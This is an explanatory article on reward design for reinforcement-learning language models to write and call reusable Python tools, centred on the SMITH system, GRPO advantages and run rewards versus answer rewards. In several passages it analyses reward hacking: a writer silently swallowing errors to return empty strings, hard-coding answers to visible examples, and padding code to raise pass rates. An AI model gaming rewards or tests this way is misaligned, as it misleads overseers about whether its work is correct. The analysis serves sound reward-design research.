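# Reward design for tool creation: training models to build tools from execution results, without a quality judge

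## What it means to train a model to build tools

Language models make mistakes when they compute in prose. To say how many 1s there are in the binary form of 76,778,227, a model can write out the digits and count them, or it can call a function that does the counting:

```python
def count_one_bits(n):
    return bin(n).count('1')
```

The function correctly returns 14, and it works on any other non-negative integer. A *tool* is a function like this one, which a model writes and stores so that it can answer many questions. Each tool has a *schema*, a structured description of its name, its parameters and their types. Here the schema would give the name `count_one_bits` and one required parameter, `n`, an integer. Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this function as an example of a good tool in *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*. Their system, SMITH,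 uses reinforcement learning to train a language model both to write tools and to call them.

A reward based only on execution results can teach a model to write useful tools if it counts correct answers to questions the model did not see while writing them. Rewarding code merely for running does not teach this, because a function that returns an empty string earns the full reward. Only one controlled comparison tests whether a second model should also grade each tool's quality. In it, Tam and colleagues' model did worse without the grader on three of four test sets and equally well on the fourth.

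### Writers and callers

The *writer* produces the function and its schema. The *caller* reads a question, chooses the arguments and issues the call. An ordinary Python interpreter then runs the code and returns the result. One model can do both jobs, but Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) separated them to save money in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. GPT-4 wrote a tool once for each kind of question, and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo called it on every later question of that kind. They report accuracy equivalent to using GPT-4 for both jobs.

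In that system the caller reads the function's code, along with worked examples of how to turn a question into a call. In SMITH it reads only the schema, so it has to guess at anything the schema leaves out. One of Tam and colleagues' examples is an equation solver whose single parameter is a string, described as "The equation to solve". The algorithm handles polynomials of any degree, but a caller may easily write the equation in a notation that the code cannot parse.

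Many systems have models write code without producing tools in this sense. ReTool, which Tam and colleagues use as a baseline, has the model write a new program for each question, read the output and discard the program. Even a function with parameters may not be very reusable. *Automated Creation of Reusable and Diverse Toolsets for Enhancing LLM Reasoning*, by Ma, Huang and colleagues, illustrates this with a merry-go-round problem. A horse at 24 feet makes 32 revolutions, and the task is to find how many a horse at 8 feet must make to cover the same distance. A function `cal_revolution(radius1, rev1, radius2)` gives the answer, 96, and works for similar merry-go-round questions. It is not obviously useful for working out how far someone walks in 25 minutes at a pace of 300 metres every 10 minutes, although both questions need only a ratio. Ma and colleagues prefer a function that computes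 the ratio and leaves the final multiplication to the caller. Reusability is therefore a matter of degree, and a more general function computes less of the answer and relies on the caller to recognise that the question needs a ratio.

### Tools from a frozen model

The earlier systems for making tools prompt a trained model, run the tools it writes and keep the ones that pass. They don't change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

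LATM, the method of Cai and colleagues, shows the writer three solved examples of a task. If the proposed function throws an error, LATM adds the error message to the prompt and the writer tries again. The writer then turns three more questions into unit tests, which compare the output of a call with the known answer. If a test fails, the writer corrects the call, never the function, so this stage serves partly to collect correct calls for the caller to imitate.

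In *CRAFT*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 solve training problems one by one and threw out the wrong solutions. GPT-4 then rewrote the remaining solutions as general functions, which the researchers checked again before removing duplicates. For each new question, a retrieval step looks for matching functions. The toolsets cost around $2,500 to build.

Unlike both of those methods, *TroVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) doesn't need known answers. It takes questions in a stream and samples five responses in each of three modes: import functions from the current toolbox, create a new function, or use neither. It discards responses that fail to execute and selects the most common answer among the rest, breaking ties in favor of the program with the fewest operations. It then adds any new function in the selected response to the toolbox. TroVE also periodically deletes functions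 that are used too little. The threshold is half the base-10 logarithm of the number of questions so far, so after a thousand questions it deletes any function used only once.

KTCE, the method of Ma and colleagues, comes closest to optimising its tools. It sorts the knowledge behind the training problems into a tree of topics and concepts, and a model writes functions for each branch. KTCE then counts how often solutions call each function and how often those calls give accurate results, and the model selects, alters and recombines functions over several rounds. Ma and colleagues chose this evolutionary approach because tools are Python functions and "cannot compute gradients", the slopes that ordinary training follows. *ToolLibGen* (2025), a later method that also relies on prompting, accepts a tool only if a solver model reaches the correct answer with it. Otherwise, it sends the failed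 attempt back to the tool's writer to revise the tool.

All of these methods select tools without changing the model that writes them. Suppose a model writes a usable tool one time in five. A filter will pick out that one, and an error message in the prompt may improve the next attempt at the same task, but on a new task the model will still write a usable tool only one time in five.

### How a reward changes the writer

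Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights. No gradient passes through the Python function, but training doesn't need one, because the model assigned a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the function it wrote, and those probabilities depend smoothly on the weights. Training makes a tool's tokens more likely if the tool earns a high reward and less likely if it earns a low one.

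Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats an attempt's reward as high or low relative to the rewards of other attempts at the same prompt. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the workhorse for improving reasoning in language models, and describes the procedure roughly as follows.

1. The model makes a group of *G* complete attempts, or *rollouts*, at one prompt. When the task is to write a tool, each rollout is a function with its schema.
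2. A reward function gives rollout *i* a number, *r*<sub>i</sub>.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an *advantage*, the distance of the reward from the group's average, μ, in units of the group's standard deviation, σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative one, within limits on how far a single update can go.

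A group of four rollouts with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0 has a mean reward of 0.75. Dividing by the group size when calculating the standard deviation, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does, gives 0.43, so the advantages are +0.58 for each of the first three rollouts and −1.73 for the last. Many versions of the formula, including the one in *MDP-GRPO* (2026), add a tiny constant to the denominator, which prevents division by zero and otherwise has little effect.

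Under this formula, rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 produce practically the same advantages as 1, 1, 1 and 0, so even when every tool in a group is poor, training still pushes the model toward the best of them. If every rollout gets the same reward, whether all four tools are perfect or all four crash, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens especially on tasks that are too easy or too hard. Every token in a rollout also gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the code or the schema, so the model can't tell from the reward alone which of the two was at fault.

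Step 4 limits each update using ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. For each token, the objective takes the smaller of ρ*A* and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a token in a good rollout is 1 + ε times as likely as before, raising its probability further in that update doesn't increase the objective. An optional penalty also keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

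SMITH trains with a variant, decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation, from *DAPO* (2025). DAPO keeps the advantage formula but changes other parts of the algorithm. It allows larger increases in probability than decreases. With a limit of 0.2 both ways, there is no benefit to raising a token's probability from 0.01 to more than 0.012 in one update, so the model is slow to adopt an unusual but good idea. A higher upper limit speeds this up. DAPO also requires every group in a batch to contain at least one right and one wrong response. To ensure this, the algorithm samples more prompts than it needs and drops those that would give no signal, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes. A further term in the reward discourages overlong responses.

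Tam and colleagues sample eight rollouts per prompt. In a group of that size, if one rollout earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. One good tool among eight can therefore change the writer considerably, provided that the tool earns a reward of 1.

### Four meanings of success

Most of the difficulty lies in that proviso, and the phrase "execution success" tends to hide it because it has several meanings. It can mean that the code *parses*, i.e. that its syntax is valid Python. It can mean that the code *runs*, which is itself ambiguous, because Python will load a function that refers to an undefined helper and raise the error only when someone calls the function. It can mean that the call *returns a value* rather than nothing or an empty string. Or it can mean that the final *answer* is right, which depends on the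 caller as well as the tool, since a caller may choose the wrong arguments for a correct function.

A *run reward* credits code that parses or executes without error, whatever it returns. An *answer reward* credits correct final answers obtained by calling the tool. The two differ on code that runs but returns nothing useful. When Tam and colleagues ran KTCE on a small model, for example, some of the tools it produced were a single line returning an empty string. The two rewards are also easy to confuse. The same paper describes its training run without a quality grader as relying on "execution success", but the signal it elsewhere calls execution accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

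A *quality judge* is a language model that reads a tool and scores its code and schema. SMITH's judge is instructed not to simulate the code's execution, which the instructions describe as unreliable, but to look for visible faults such as unfinished branches, hard-coded limits or a schema that describes more than the code does. In the instructions' worked examples, the bit-counting function gets 4 out of 5 for overall quality, losing a point because it does not validate its input. A neatly written solver for quadratic equations gets 1 because the task calls for equations of higher degree.

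An *answer checker* only decides whether a final answer matches the known one, so it doesn't need to see the tool. Comparing strings is often enough, but it would reject "0.5" where the key has "1/2", so SMITH also uses a language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Tam and colleagues call this model a judge too. Training without a quality judge therefore removes the judgment of the tool's quality, but a language model may still check the answers.

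### Four tools for one task

Tam and colleagues train SMITH on 13 kinds of task, one of which is finding the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides every number in a list. The model that writes the tool sees examples with two numbers, none above 500, but the tool is graded on questions with three or four numbers between 1,000 and 5,000.

Suppose a writer produces four tools for this task. The tools and any scores attached to them are invented for illustration.

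| Tool | What it does | Call runs | Returns a usable value | Right for two numbers | Right for three or four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Takes a list of any length and returns its greatest common divisor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Takes exactly two numbers and returns theirs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in one call |
| C | Takes a list and returns an empty string | Yes | No | No | No |
| D | Calls a helper function that does not exist, and crashes | No | No | No | No |

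Even D parses, so a syntax check alone would pass all four tools. B is the most likely to mislead, because it works on every example its writer saw. For 1,200, 1,800 and 2,700, the right answer is 300, but a caller that passes B the first two numbers gets 600. The caller would have to call B again with 600 and 2,700 to get 300.

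## Rewarding code that runs

A run reward gives tools A, B and C the same score because all three finish without an error. The correct tool scores no higher than the one that returns an empty string.

### Computing the reward

To compute a run reward, the training program extracts the code from the model's response and checks that Python can parse it. It then loads the function in a sandbox, an isolated process that limits the damage faulty code can do, and calls it with sample arguments. An error at any stage gives a reward of 0, and so does a call that exceeds the time limit. Otherwise the reward is 1. In outline:

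```python
def run_reward(code, arguments):
    try:
        ast.parse(code)
        run_in_sandbox(code, arguments, timeout=5)
        return 1
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

`run_in_sandbox` stands for a routine that loads the function, calls it and raises an error if time runs out. The outline ignores both the tool's return value and its schema. A tool with a misleading schema still gets the full reward, because the training program supplies the arguments and no caller has to work them out from the schema.

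The result depends on the sample arguments. Tool B runs when called with two numbers and crashes when called with three. A run reward can therefore expose a tool that is too narrow, but only if the sample arguments go beyond the examples the writer saw.

Some checks require slightly more. In *RLAR* (2026), a model writes reward functions for training, and the check imports each function, calls it on one minimal made-up input and requires it to return a number. Of 118 functions, 112 passed. If the task called for a number, this check would reject tool C for returning an empty string, but it would still pass a function that always returned 0.

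The reward has to be calculated differently when a model writes several pieces of code in one attempt. *Tool-R1* (2025) bases it on the proportion of code blocks that parse, how often the parsed code runs without errors, and a score for the final answer. A proportion can rise without any improvement in the code that matters. If two blocks out of four run, adding four blocks that only print a number raises the share that run from 50% to 75%.

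*CodeDance* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about images by writing code, instead deducts 0.5 for each turn in which the code fails. Earlier turns receive a discounted part of that penalty. This locates a failure more precisely than a single reward for the whole attempt, but a call that runs and returns nonsense is still not penalized.

### What the writer learns

Suppose the test calls give all four tools arguments they accept. Tools A, B and C each get a reward of 1 and D gets 0, so the advantages are +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D. Training therefore reinforces the empty tool as much as the good one.

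A run reward tends to strengthen whatever working code the model already writes most often, useful or not. Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one copy of A, six of C (the empty tool) and one of D (which crashes). Each of the seven tools that run gets an advantage of +0.38, and the crash gets −2.65. Six of the seven positive advantages therefore go to the empty tool.

The writer could repair D by supplying the missing helper function, or more easily by wrapping the call in a `try` block that returns an empty string when anything goes wrong. The `try` block turns D into C and raises the reward from 0 to 1. Writing the helper would earn the same reward but add more code that might crash. Tam and colleagues list silently swallowed errors among the faults that SMITH's quality judge should look for, but a run reward does not discourage them. Hiding the error leaves the caller worse off,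 since an error message would at least show what went wrong.

All this is a prediction from the formula. None of the systems described here trains a tool writer on a run reward alone, so they don't show how often a model would end up writing empty tools.

### When every tool runs

Once all the tools in a group run, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no further training signal, no matter how many of those tools are useless.

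The signal fades well before that. With eight rollouts per prompt, a group is informative only if at least one tool runs and at least one crashes. The figures below assume that every tool has the same independent chance of running.

| Chance that a tool runs | Groups with a usable signal | Prompts sampled per usable group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 34% | 3 |
| 99% | 8% | 13 |
| 99.9% | 0.8% | 125 |

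A writer with the 94.9% pass rate in *RLAR* would already be near the second row. DAPO would keep sampling prompts to find the occasional crash. Training on those crashes would teach the writer to avoid rare errors, but not to build tools that give right answers.

Uniform groups can be common. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model to use a calculator in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Although they rewarded final answers, DAPO discarded 60.7% of groups because the responses were all right or all wrong. Their GRPO run kept such groups, and its reward and tool use collapsed after roughly 30 steps. The best usable GRPO model solved 44.8% of held-out puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 66.0% for DAPO.

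Xu and Wang blame the collapse on keeping these groups while dividing by an unstable standard deviation. The two runs also differed in sampling temperature and learning rate, so the filtering may not explain the whole gap. Rewarding code that runs would probably produce uniform groups sooner than rewarding correct answers did, because writing code that runs is usually easier than writing code that gives the right answer.

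### Separate values for separate failures

Early work on code generation tried to get more information out of execution by giving each kind of failure its own value. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses four:

- +1 if the program passes all its unit tests
- −0.3 if it runs but fails a test
- −0.6 if it causes a runtime error
- −1 if it doesn't compile

On this scale, a program that runs but fails its unit tests scores higher than one that crashes, so a model can learn even when none of its programs is correct. When there are no unit tests, the same system awards +1 if the program compiles and −1 if it doesn't. All four tools for the greatest common divisor would then earn +1.

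The scale does better with tests, but it can still rank tools in the wrong order. Suppose the unit test gives each tool three numbers. Tool A passes and earns +1. B accepts only two numbers, so it raises an error and earns −0.6, the same as D. C returns its empty string, fails the test and earns −0.3. GRPO's formula would give advantages of +1.70 for A, −0.72 for B and D, and −0.26 for C. Training would strongly favour A, but it would discourage B, which works for two numbers, more than C, which never works.

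*CodeRL* (2022), an earlier system, used reinforcement learning to train a model to generate programs. The trained model produced compile errors less often than the same base model with ordinary fine-tuning, but its programs still had runtime errors. That isn't surprising, since a program has to compile before it can fail at runtime.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing rewards for code generation on execution whenever an "oracle" is available. The survey treats functional correctness as the goal, which tests establish, and the program is run only to obtain their results. The recommendation therefore doesn't support rewarding code merely for running.

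### A little credit for queries that run

Text-to-SQL researchers have looked more closely at small rewards for code that runs. In this task, a model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, and the training program compares the query's result with the known answer.

According to *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025), a reward for exact answers alone is too sparse to provide useful feedback. The paper instead penalises queries that fail to execute and gives a base reward to those that run. Queries earn an additional reward for returning part of the answer and a much larger one for returning exactly the right rows.

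*Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025) uses a simpler scale. A query earns 1 if its result exactly matches the known answer, 0.1 if it merely runs and 0 otherwise. A partly correct result earns no extra credit, on the grounds that partial rewards can be distracting or confounding.

A reward of 0.1 looks too small to matter, but the system trains with GRPO, so its effect depends on the other rewards in the group:

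| Rewards in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | +1.72, −0.49, −0.49, −0.74 |

No query in the first group is right, so the small credit for running gives the same advantage as a pure run reward would. In the second group, one right query raises the average above the score of the queries that merely run, so training makes them less likely. Training therefore favors queries that merely run while the model can't answer the question, but discourages them once it sometimes can. The same scale applied to tools would reinforce an empty tool whenever another tool in its group crashed and none was right.

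Running is also better evidence of progress in SQL than in the greatest-common-divisor task. A query fails if it refers to a column that doesn't exist, so a query that runs usually has the right table and column names. The empty tool can run without meeting any comparable requirement.

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, reports that the system's 32-billion-parameter version answered 71.83% of the test questions correctly on BIRD, a standard benchmark. At its release, it led the category for single models that make one attempt. The survey also attributes the result to carefully filtered training data and a strong supervised starting point. Training can therefore succeed with a small credit for code that runs, but this result doesn't show how much the credit contributed.

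### Leaving the run reward out

A run reward was deliberately left out of the main experiments on two systems that train models to use a Python interpreter for mathematics. Neither system stores its code as tools.

*ToRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. It also describes a penalty of 0.5 for responses containing code that can't execute, motivated by a correlation between successful execution and correct answers. It omits this penalty from its default experiments and examines it in a separate analysis. A correct response with broken code would still score 0.5, so the penalty is too small to make a wrong answer preferable to a right one. But when every answer in a group is wrong, only the penalty can make their rewards differ. The correlation doesn't guarantee that such a penalty would help, because a model can avoid it by writing simpler code, or none, without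 getting better at the mathematics.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReTool*, reward only the answer, with the same values of 1 and −1. They say they left out a reward for executable code to reduce reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the designers wanted, and to encourage more diverse ways of solving problems.

Their model learned to write working code anyway. By the end of training, nearly 98% of its responses contained code, and its programs were almost five times as long as before. The last piece of code in correct responses ran close to 100% of the time throughout training, while the rate for incorrect responses declined. Rewarding correct answers can indirectly favour working code, because code that crashes gives the model no result to use.

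The model had help learning to write code that runs. Before reinforcement learning, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked solutions containing code, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 40.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 67.0%. During training, the interpreter also returned error messages to the model. In one example, the model called an undefined function, `greedy()`, received the error and rewrote the code to include the definition. A model that started with mostly broken code, or never received error messages, might need an added reward for code that runs. The main experiments show that this reward was unnecessary here, but they don't show that it would have done harm, because they include no version with it.

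### Empty tools in KTCE

Tam and colleagues got empty tools, real counterparts of tool C, when they ran KTCE with the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they used for SMITH. KTCE groups similar candidate functions, executes them and chooses one from each group by majority vote. It also executes revised and additional functions before accepting them. For 12 of the 25 tasks in the breakdown, it still produced a tool whose only instruction was `return ""`.

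The clearest case is group anagrams, a task that involves sorting words into sets with the same letters. The model responded to all 200 questions and got every one wrong. Code that calls an empty tool runs without errors, but the result is an empty string, which the grader marks incorrect. Two other tasks with empty tools also scored 0%, but the connection to the model often failed during those tasks. The model responded to only 64 of 210 questions in one and none in the other, so the empty tools may not be the only cause of those scores.

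Accuracy was high on some tasks with empty tools, at 96.2% for greatest common divisors and 96.7% for syllogisms, because KTCE's last step can recover an answer the model reached by its own reasoning. It was only 18.1% for least common multiples, where the tool was just as empty. Neither clean execution nor the final score would reliably have identified the tools that did nothing.

These results come from a small model, not the GPT-3.5 Turbo that KTCE normally uses. Tam and colleagues don't explain why KTCE didn't remove the empty tools, given that it records each tool's successes. The results show that empty tools can pass a filter based largely on execution, but because KTCE never trains the model that writes the tools, they don't show that rewarding code that runs would teach a model to write empty ones.

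### From launching to helping

Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Genesis*, measure how much can go wrong after the code starts. In their benchmark, a model must turn a plain-language requirement into a server, a program that offers a set of tools through the Model Context Protocol standard. The benchmark contains 86 reference servers with 508 tools and evaluates a model's attempts at four levels.

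1. *Surface compliance*: does the server return a valid list of tools, and does it launch and stay responsive in three separate attempts?
2. *Interface*: how closely do the tools' names and parameters match those of the reference tools?
3. *Function*: how well do the tools' outputs match the expected ones in unit tests, including stricter tests with boundary cases and invalid inputs?
4. *Usefulness*: how well does a fixed agent, based on Qwen3-14B, perform tasks with these tools, compared with the reference tools?

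The scores below are from the setting where the writer can run and repair its code for up to ten steps. All the models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

| Writer | Launches | Interface match | Strict unit tests | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.977 | 0.912 | 0.255 | 0.581 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.976 | 0.898 | 0.235 | 0.585 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.971 | 0.722 | 0.212 | 0.472 |
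| GPT-5.1 | 0.941 | 0.867 | 0.246 | 0.604 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.906 | 0.640 | 0.144 | 0.344 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.756 | 0.691 | 0.145 | 0.433 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.326 | 0.285 | 0.058 | 0.181 |

GPT-4.1 mini's servers launch more often than GPT-4.1's but help the agent less, so the model with the higher launch rate is the worse toolmaker.

The columns use different scales, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. Half of the unit-test score is for the right output fields and half is for the similarity of the text, so it isn't the proportion of tests passed. The task-success score is the reference tools' shortfall from a perfect result divided by the generated tools' shortfall. As printed, this formula gives zero for any task on which the reference tools are perfect, so the column is safer for ranking models than for estimating how many tasks they complete. The figures given here come from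 the paper's results table, and its discussion gives different figures for some models.

Xia and colleagues also report what share of attempts remains after each successive level. With repair, 91% of Qwen3-235B's attempts pass the first level and 30% pass all four, compared with 65% and 9% for Qwen3-8B.

Launching still matters a great deal when most servers don't launch. When Gemini 3 Flash can't run and repair its code, its launch score is 0.140 and its task-success score is 0.103. Execution feedback raises these to 0.977 and 0.581 without changing the model's weights. A run reward would have many failures to correct in a model that starts at 0.140. Few failures remain at 0.97, where Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B have almost the same launch rate, although Qwen3-235B's tools are clearly less useful to the agent.

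## Rewarding correct answers obtained with the tool

An answer reward depends on what a caller gets from a tool, so it distinguishes tool A, which finds greatest common divisors, from tool C, which returns an empty string. It also takes more resources to compute than a run reward. Besides a sandbox, the training program needs questions with known answers, a caller and a way to check the caller's answers.

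Tam and colleagues built SMITH around such a reward. In a *build task*, the model writes a tool and earns a reward for the answers that a caller obtains with it. In a *use task*, the same model calls a stored tool and earns a reward for its own answer. Each batch is split evenly between the two. The main run made 60 updates with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Runs took 36 to 72 hours on a single workstation GPU.

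The questions come from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of programs that generate reasoning problems, most with adjustable difficulty. Besides greatest common divisors, SMITH's training tasks include polynomial equations, Caesar ciphers and the Tower of Hanoi, all of which have exact answers.

### From four examples to a score

A build task goes as follows.

1. The writer sees four questions with their answers. It writes one Python function and one schema.
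2. The training program extracts the function and the schema. If either is missing, the attempt ends with a reward of 0. (A small format reward also depends on whether the two match.)
3. The caller receives the schema and 16 new questions, which it answers separately. It has up to five turns for each.
4. An answer checker compares each final answer with the known one.
5. The reward is the share of the 16 questions that the caller answered correctly through a successful tool call.

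In symbols, the reward is

$$r^{\text{eval}} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} c_j$$

where *c*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the answer to question *j* is right and the caller reached it through a successful call, and 0 otherwise.

The new questions stop the writer from storing answers. If the program graded a tool on the four examples, this one would get full marks on any example that mentions 12 and 18:

```python
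def solve(question):
    if "12 and 18" in question:
        return "6"
```

Three more `if` statements would cover the other examples. SMITH attaches the 16 questions and their answers to the prompt as a block of data, which the training program removes before the writer reads the rest.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use held-out cases for the same reason. In one exercise, a model sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and must write a program that reproduces the whole set. They say the hidden half discourages programs made of if-else rules for the visible cases. Their reward is all or nothing, whereas a tool in SMITH earns partial credit. They also run the program directly on the hidden inputs, so its score doesn't depend on a caller.

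When the caller sees only the schema, the writer's reward depends partly on how clearly the schema describes the tool. If the caller could also read the code, it could find the format of each argument there, and a vague description would not lower the writer's reward.

A correct answer counts only if the caller also made a successful call to the tool, because the caller may not need the tool to solve the task. Many language models, for example, can find a greatest common divisor by reasoning in prose. If such answers counted, a tool that always crashes could still earn a high score, and the reward would measure the caller's arithmetic.

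*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gentler rule used by an earlier system, DeepEyes. A model that answers questions about images gets a bonus if its answer is right and it called at least one tool. A right answer without a tool still earns the ordinary accuracy reward. This suits a system meant to answer questions. In a build task, an answer reached without the tool provides no evidence about the tool, so SMITH gives it no reward.

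### An interface with one parameter

How much the caller can learn from a schema depends on what the schema may contain, and Tam and colleagues give the writer conflicting instructions about this. They ask for separate, typed parameters and function names made of a verb and a noun, but they also require every function to be named `solve` and to take a single parameter, `question`.

With the second interface, the caller mostly copies the question into the call. The function then has to find the numbers in the text, and it may fail if the grading questions are worded differently. A poor parameter description does less damage because there is little to describe. The reward would therefore depend more on how well the function reads questions than on how clear the schema is.

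The requirement may not have applied to every run. The paper's example of a faulty tool, from an earlier configuration, has a schema that refers to a function called `find_lcm`. The four tools for greatest common divisors keep their separate numerical arguments here to make it easier to see what the caller contributes.

### Grading on harder questions

New questions of the same difficulty would not reveal the flaw in tool B, which works for any two numbers. LATM's unit tests have this weakness because they use the same kind of question as its examples.

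SMITH instead takes the examples from an easy level and the grading questions from the hardest. What changes between the levels varies by task:

| Task | Examples shown to the writer | Grading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | Two numbers, 1 to 500 | Three or four numbers, 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Polynomial equations | Degree 1 or 2 | Degree 3 to 5 |
| Base conversion | Bases 2 to 10 | Bases 2 to 16 |
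| Tower of Hanoi | 3 disks | 5 disks |
| Counting 1 bits | Integers up to 1 million | Integers from 10 million to 100 million |

The split is a demanding test for polynomial equations, because a quadratic solver handles every equation in the examples but can't solve one of degree 3. It is a much weaker test for counting bits, because most correct methods work on integers of any size. Only an unusual tool, such as a table of stored answers, would pass at the easy level and fail at the hard one.

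Tam and colleagues say that a tool that only memorises its examples scores zero on the harder questions. A tool that is merely too narrow can score higher, because a caller may find a way around its limits.

The writer can't tell from the four examples that longer lists are coming. It has to learn this from the reward, over many prompts. It could learn a general habit of writing functions that accept more than the examples require, or it could learn facts about the 13 training tasks, such as that questions about greatest common divisors come with up to four numbers. Both raise the reward equally during training, but only the general habit would help on a new kind of task.

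### Scoring the four tools

Suppose the caller simply reports what each tool returns, and the four tools get these invented results:

| Tool | Correct answers | Answer reward | Advantage | Advantage under a run reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any length of list | 14 of 16 | 0.875 | +1.66 | +0.58 |
| B, two numbers only | 4 of 16 | 0.25 | −0.09 | +0.58 |
| C, empty string | 0 of 16 | 0 | −0.79 | +0.58 |
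| D, crashes | 0 of 16 | 0 | −0.79 | −1.73 |

With tool A, the caller misses two questions because it left a number out of the list. With tool B, the caller gets four right, either because it combined two calls or because the first two numbers happened to have the same greatest common divisor as the whole list.

Training now reinforces only the general tool. B answers a quarter of the questions, but its advantage is slightly negative because the group's average reward is 0.28. If the other three tools in the group were useless, B would be the best, with an advantage of +1.73. The same reward can therefore push an unskilled writer toward narrow tools that sometimes work, then away from them once it begins to write general ones.

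C and D get the same advantage. In one sense this is correct, because a writer that goes from code that crashes to code that returns nothing is no closer to a right answer. But code that crashes because one helper function is missing may need only a small edit to become a working tool, and the answer reward doesn't reflect that.

This matters most when the writer is weak. A group in which every tool scores 0 provides no signal, even if one contains a nearly correct algorithm. Xu and Wang found a related limit when they sampled 16 responses per puzzle. Training mostly increased the number of puzzles that the model solved on nearly all 16 attempts, while puzzles with no correct attempt remained difficult. An answer reward is therefore better at improving a writer that sometimes succeeds than at producing the first success.

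### Sixteen questions or one

The share of correct answers on 16 questions is only an estimate of how well a tool works. If a tool leads to the right answer with probability *p*, and the questions are independent, the standard error of its score on *K* questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

For a tool that is right half the time, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.125 with 16 questions and 0.5 with one. With a single question, the reward is either 0 or 1, so it always differs from the tool's true accuracy by 0.5.

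The size of the error matters because training depends on comparing tools. If one tool is right 90% of the time and another 50%, testing each on one question gives the better tool a higher score in only 45% of comparisons, and half are ties. With 16 questions each, the better tool scores higher more than 99% of the time. But when the tools are closer in accuracy, at 60% and 50%, the worse one still scores higher in about 23% of 16-question comparisons.

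*Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (2025) presents SAGE, a system close to the one-question end of this range. Its agent works through a chain of related tasks and can save skills, its equivalent of tools. It earns an extra reward of 1 when it completes a task using a skill from an earlier one. The basic version chains two tasks, so a skill from the first can be reused on only one later task, though the paper also tries chains of three. Tam and colleagues argue that relying on one question for creation and one for validation limits how well the skills generalise. In their own ablation, a version with *K* = 1 did worse than full SMITH on three of four test sets and better on the fourth.

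Using more questions makes the rewards less noisy, but the advantages can still be noisy. Suppose four different tools are each right half the time, and by luck they answer 7, 8, 8 and 9 of the 16 questions correctly. Their rewards are close together, but the formula divides by a standard deviation of only 0.044. This gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, which are nearly as large as those in a group that contains a very good tool and a useless one. Over many prompts these errors should mostly cancel, since luck isn't tied to any particular way of writing tools.

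Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in rewards of this general kind. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but can also lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a penalty for moving away from the original model. SMITH has both a fixed budget of 60 updates and a small penalty. A lucky draw of questions disturbs the reward in a similar way to a random checking error, so the extra questions are probably worth more here than they would be in a very long run.

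They also take a lot of compute. With eight tools for each prompt and 16 questions for each tool, one build prompt requires up to 128 conversations with the caller, and each conversation may include several calls.

### The caller's effect on the reward

The reward also depends on which model calls the tool. Tam and colleagues gave tools written by their trained 4-billion-parameter model to two models they had not trained. On ten kinds of task absent from SMITH's training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 74.5% of answers right with these tools. LFM2.5, a model with 350 million parameters, got 42.9% right with them and 11.6% without a tool. The tools helped the small model, but a reward based on its answers would be much lower than one based on the large model's.

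If the reward falls by the same proportion for every tool, the advantages stay the same, but the comparison becomes less reliable. If a weak caller halved all the scores in the greatest-common-divisor example, the gap between A and B would shrink from 0.625 to 0.3125, and the standard error of A's score would rise from 0.083 to 0.124.

The greater difficulty is that callers differ in which tools they can use. A strong caller may work around B's two-number limit by calling it again with the first result. B would then score almost as well as A, so the reward would do little to steer the writer toward the general function. A strong caller can also guess the right format from a vague schema. A weak caller may fail with a good tool because it can't assemble a list correctly, and may do better with a cruder tool that takes simpler inputs.

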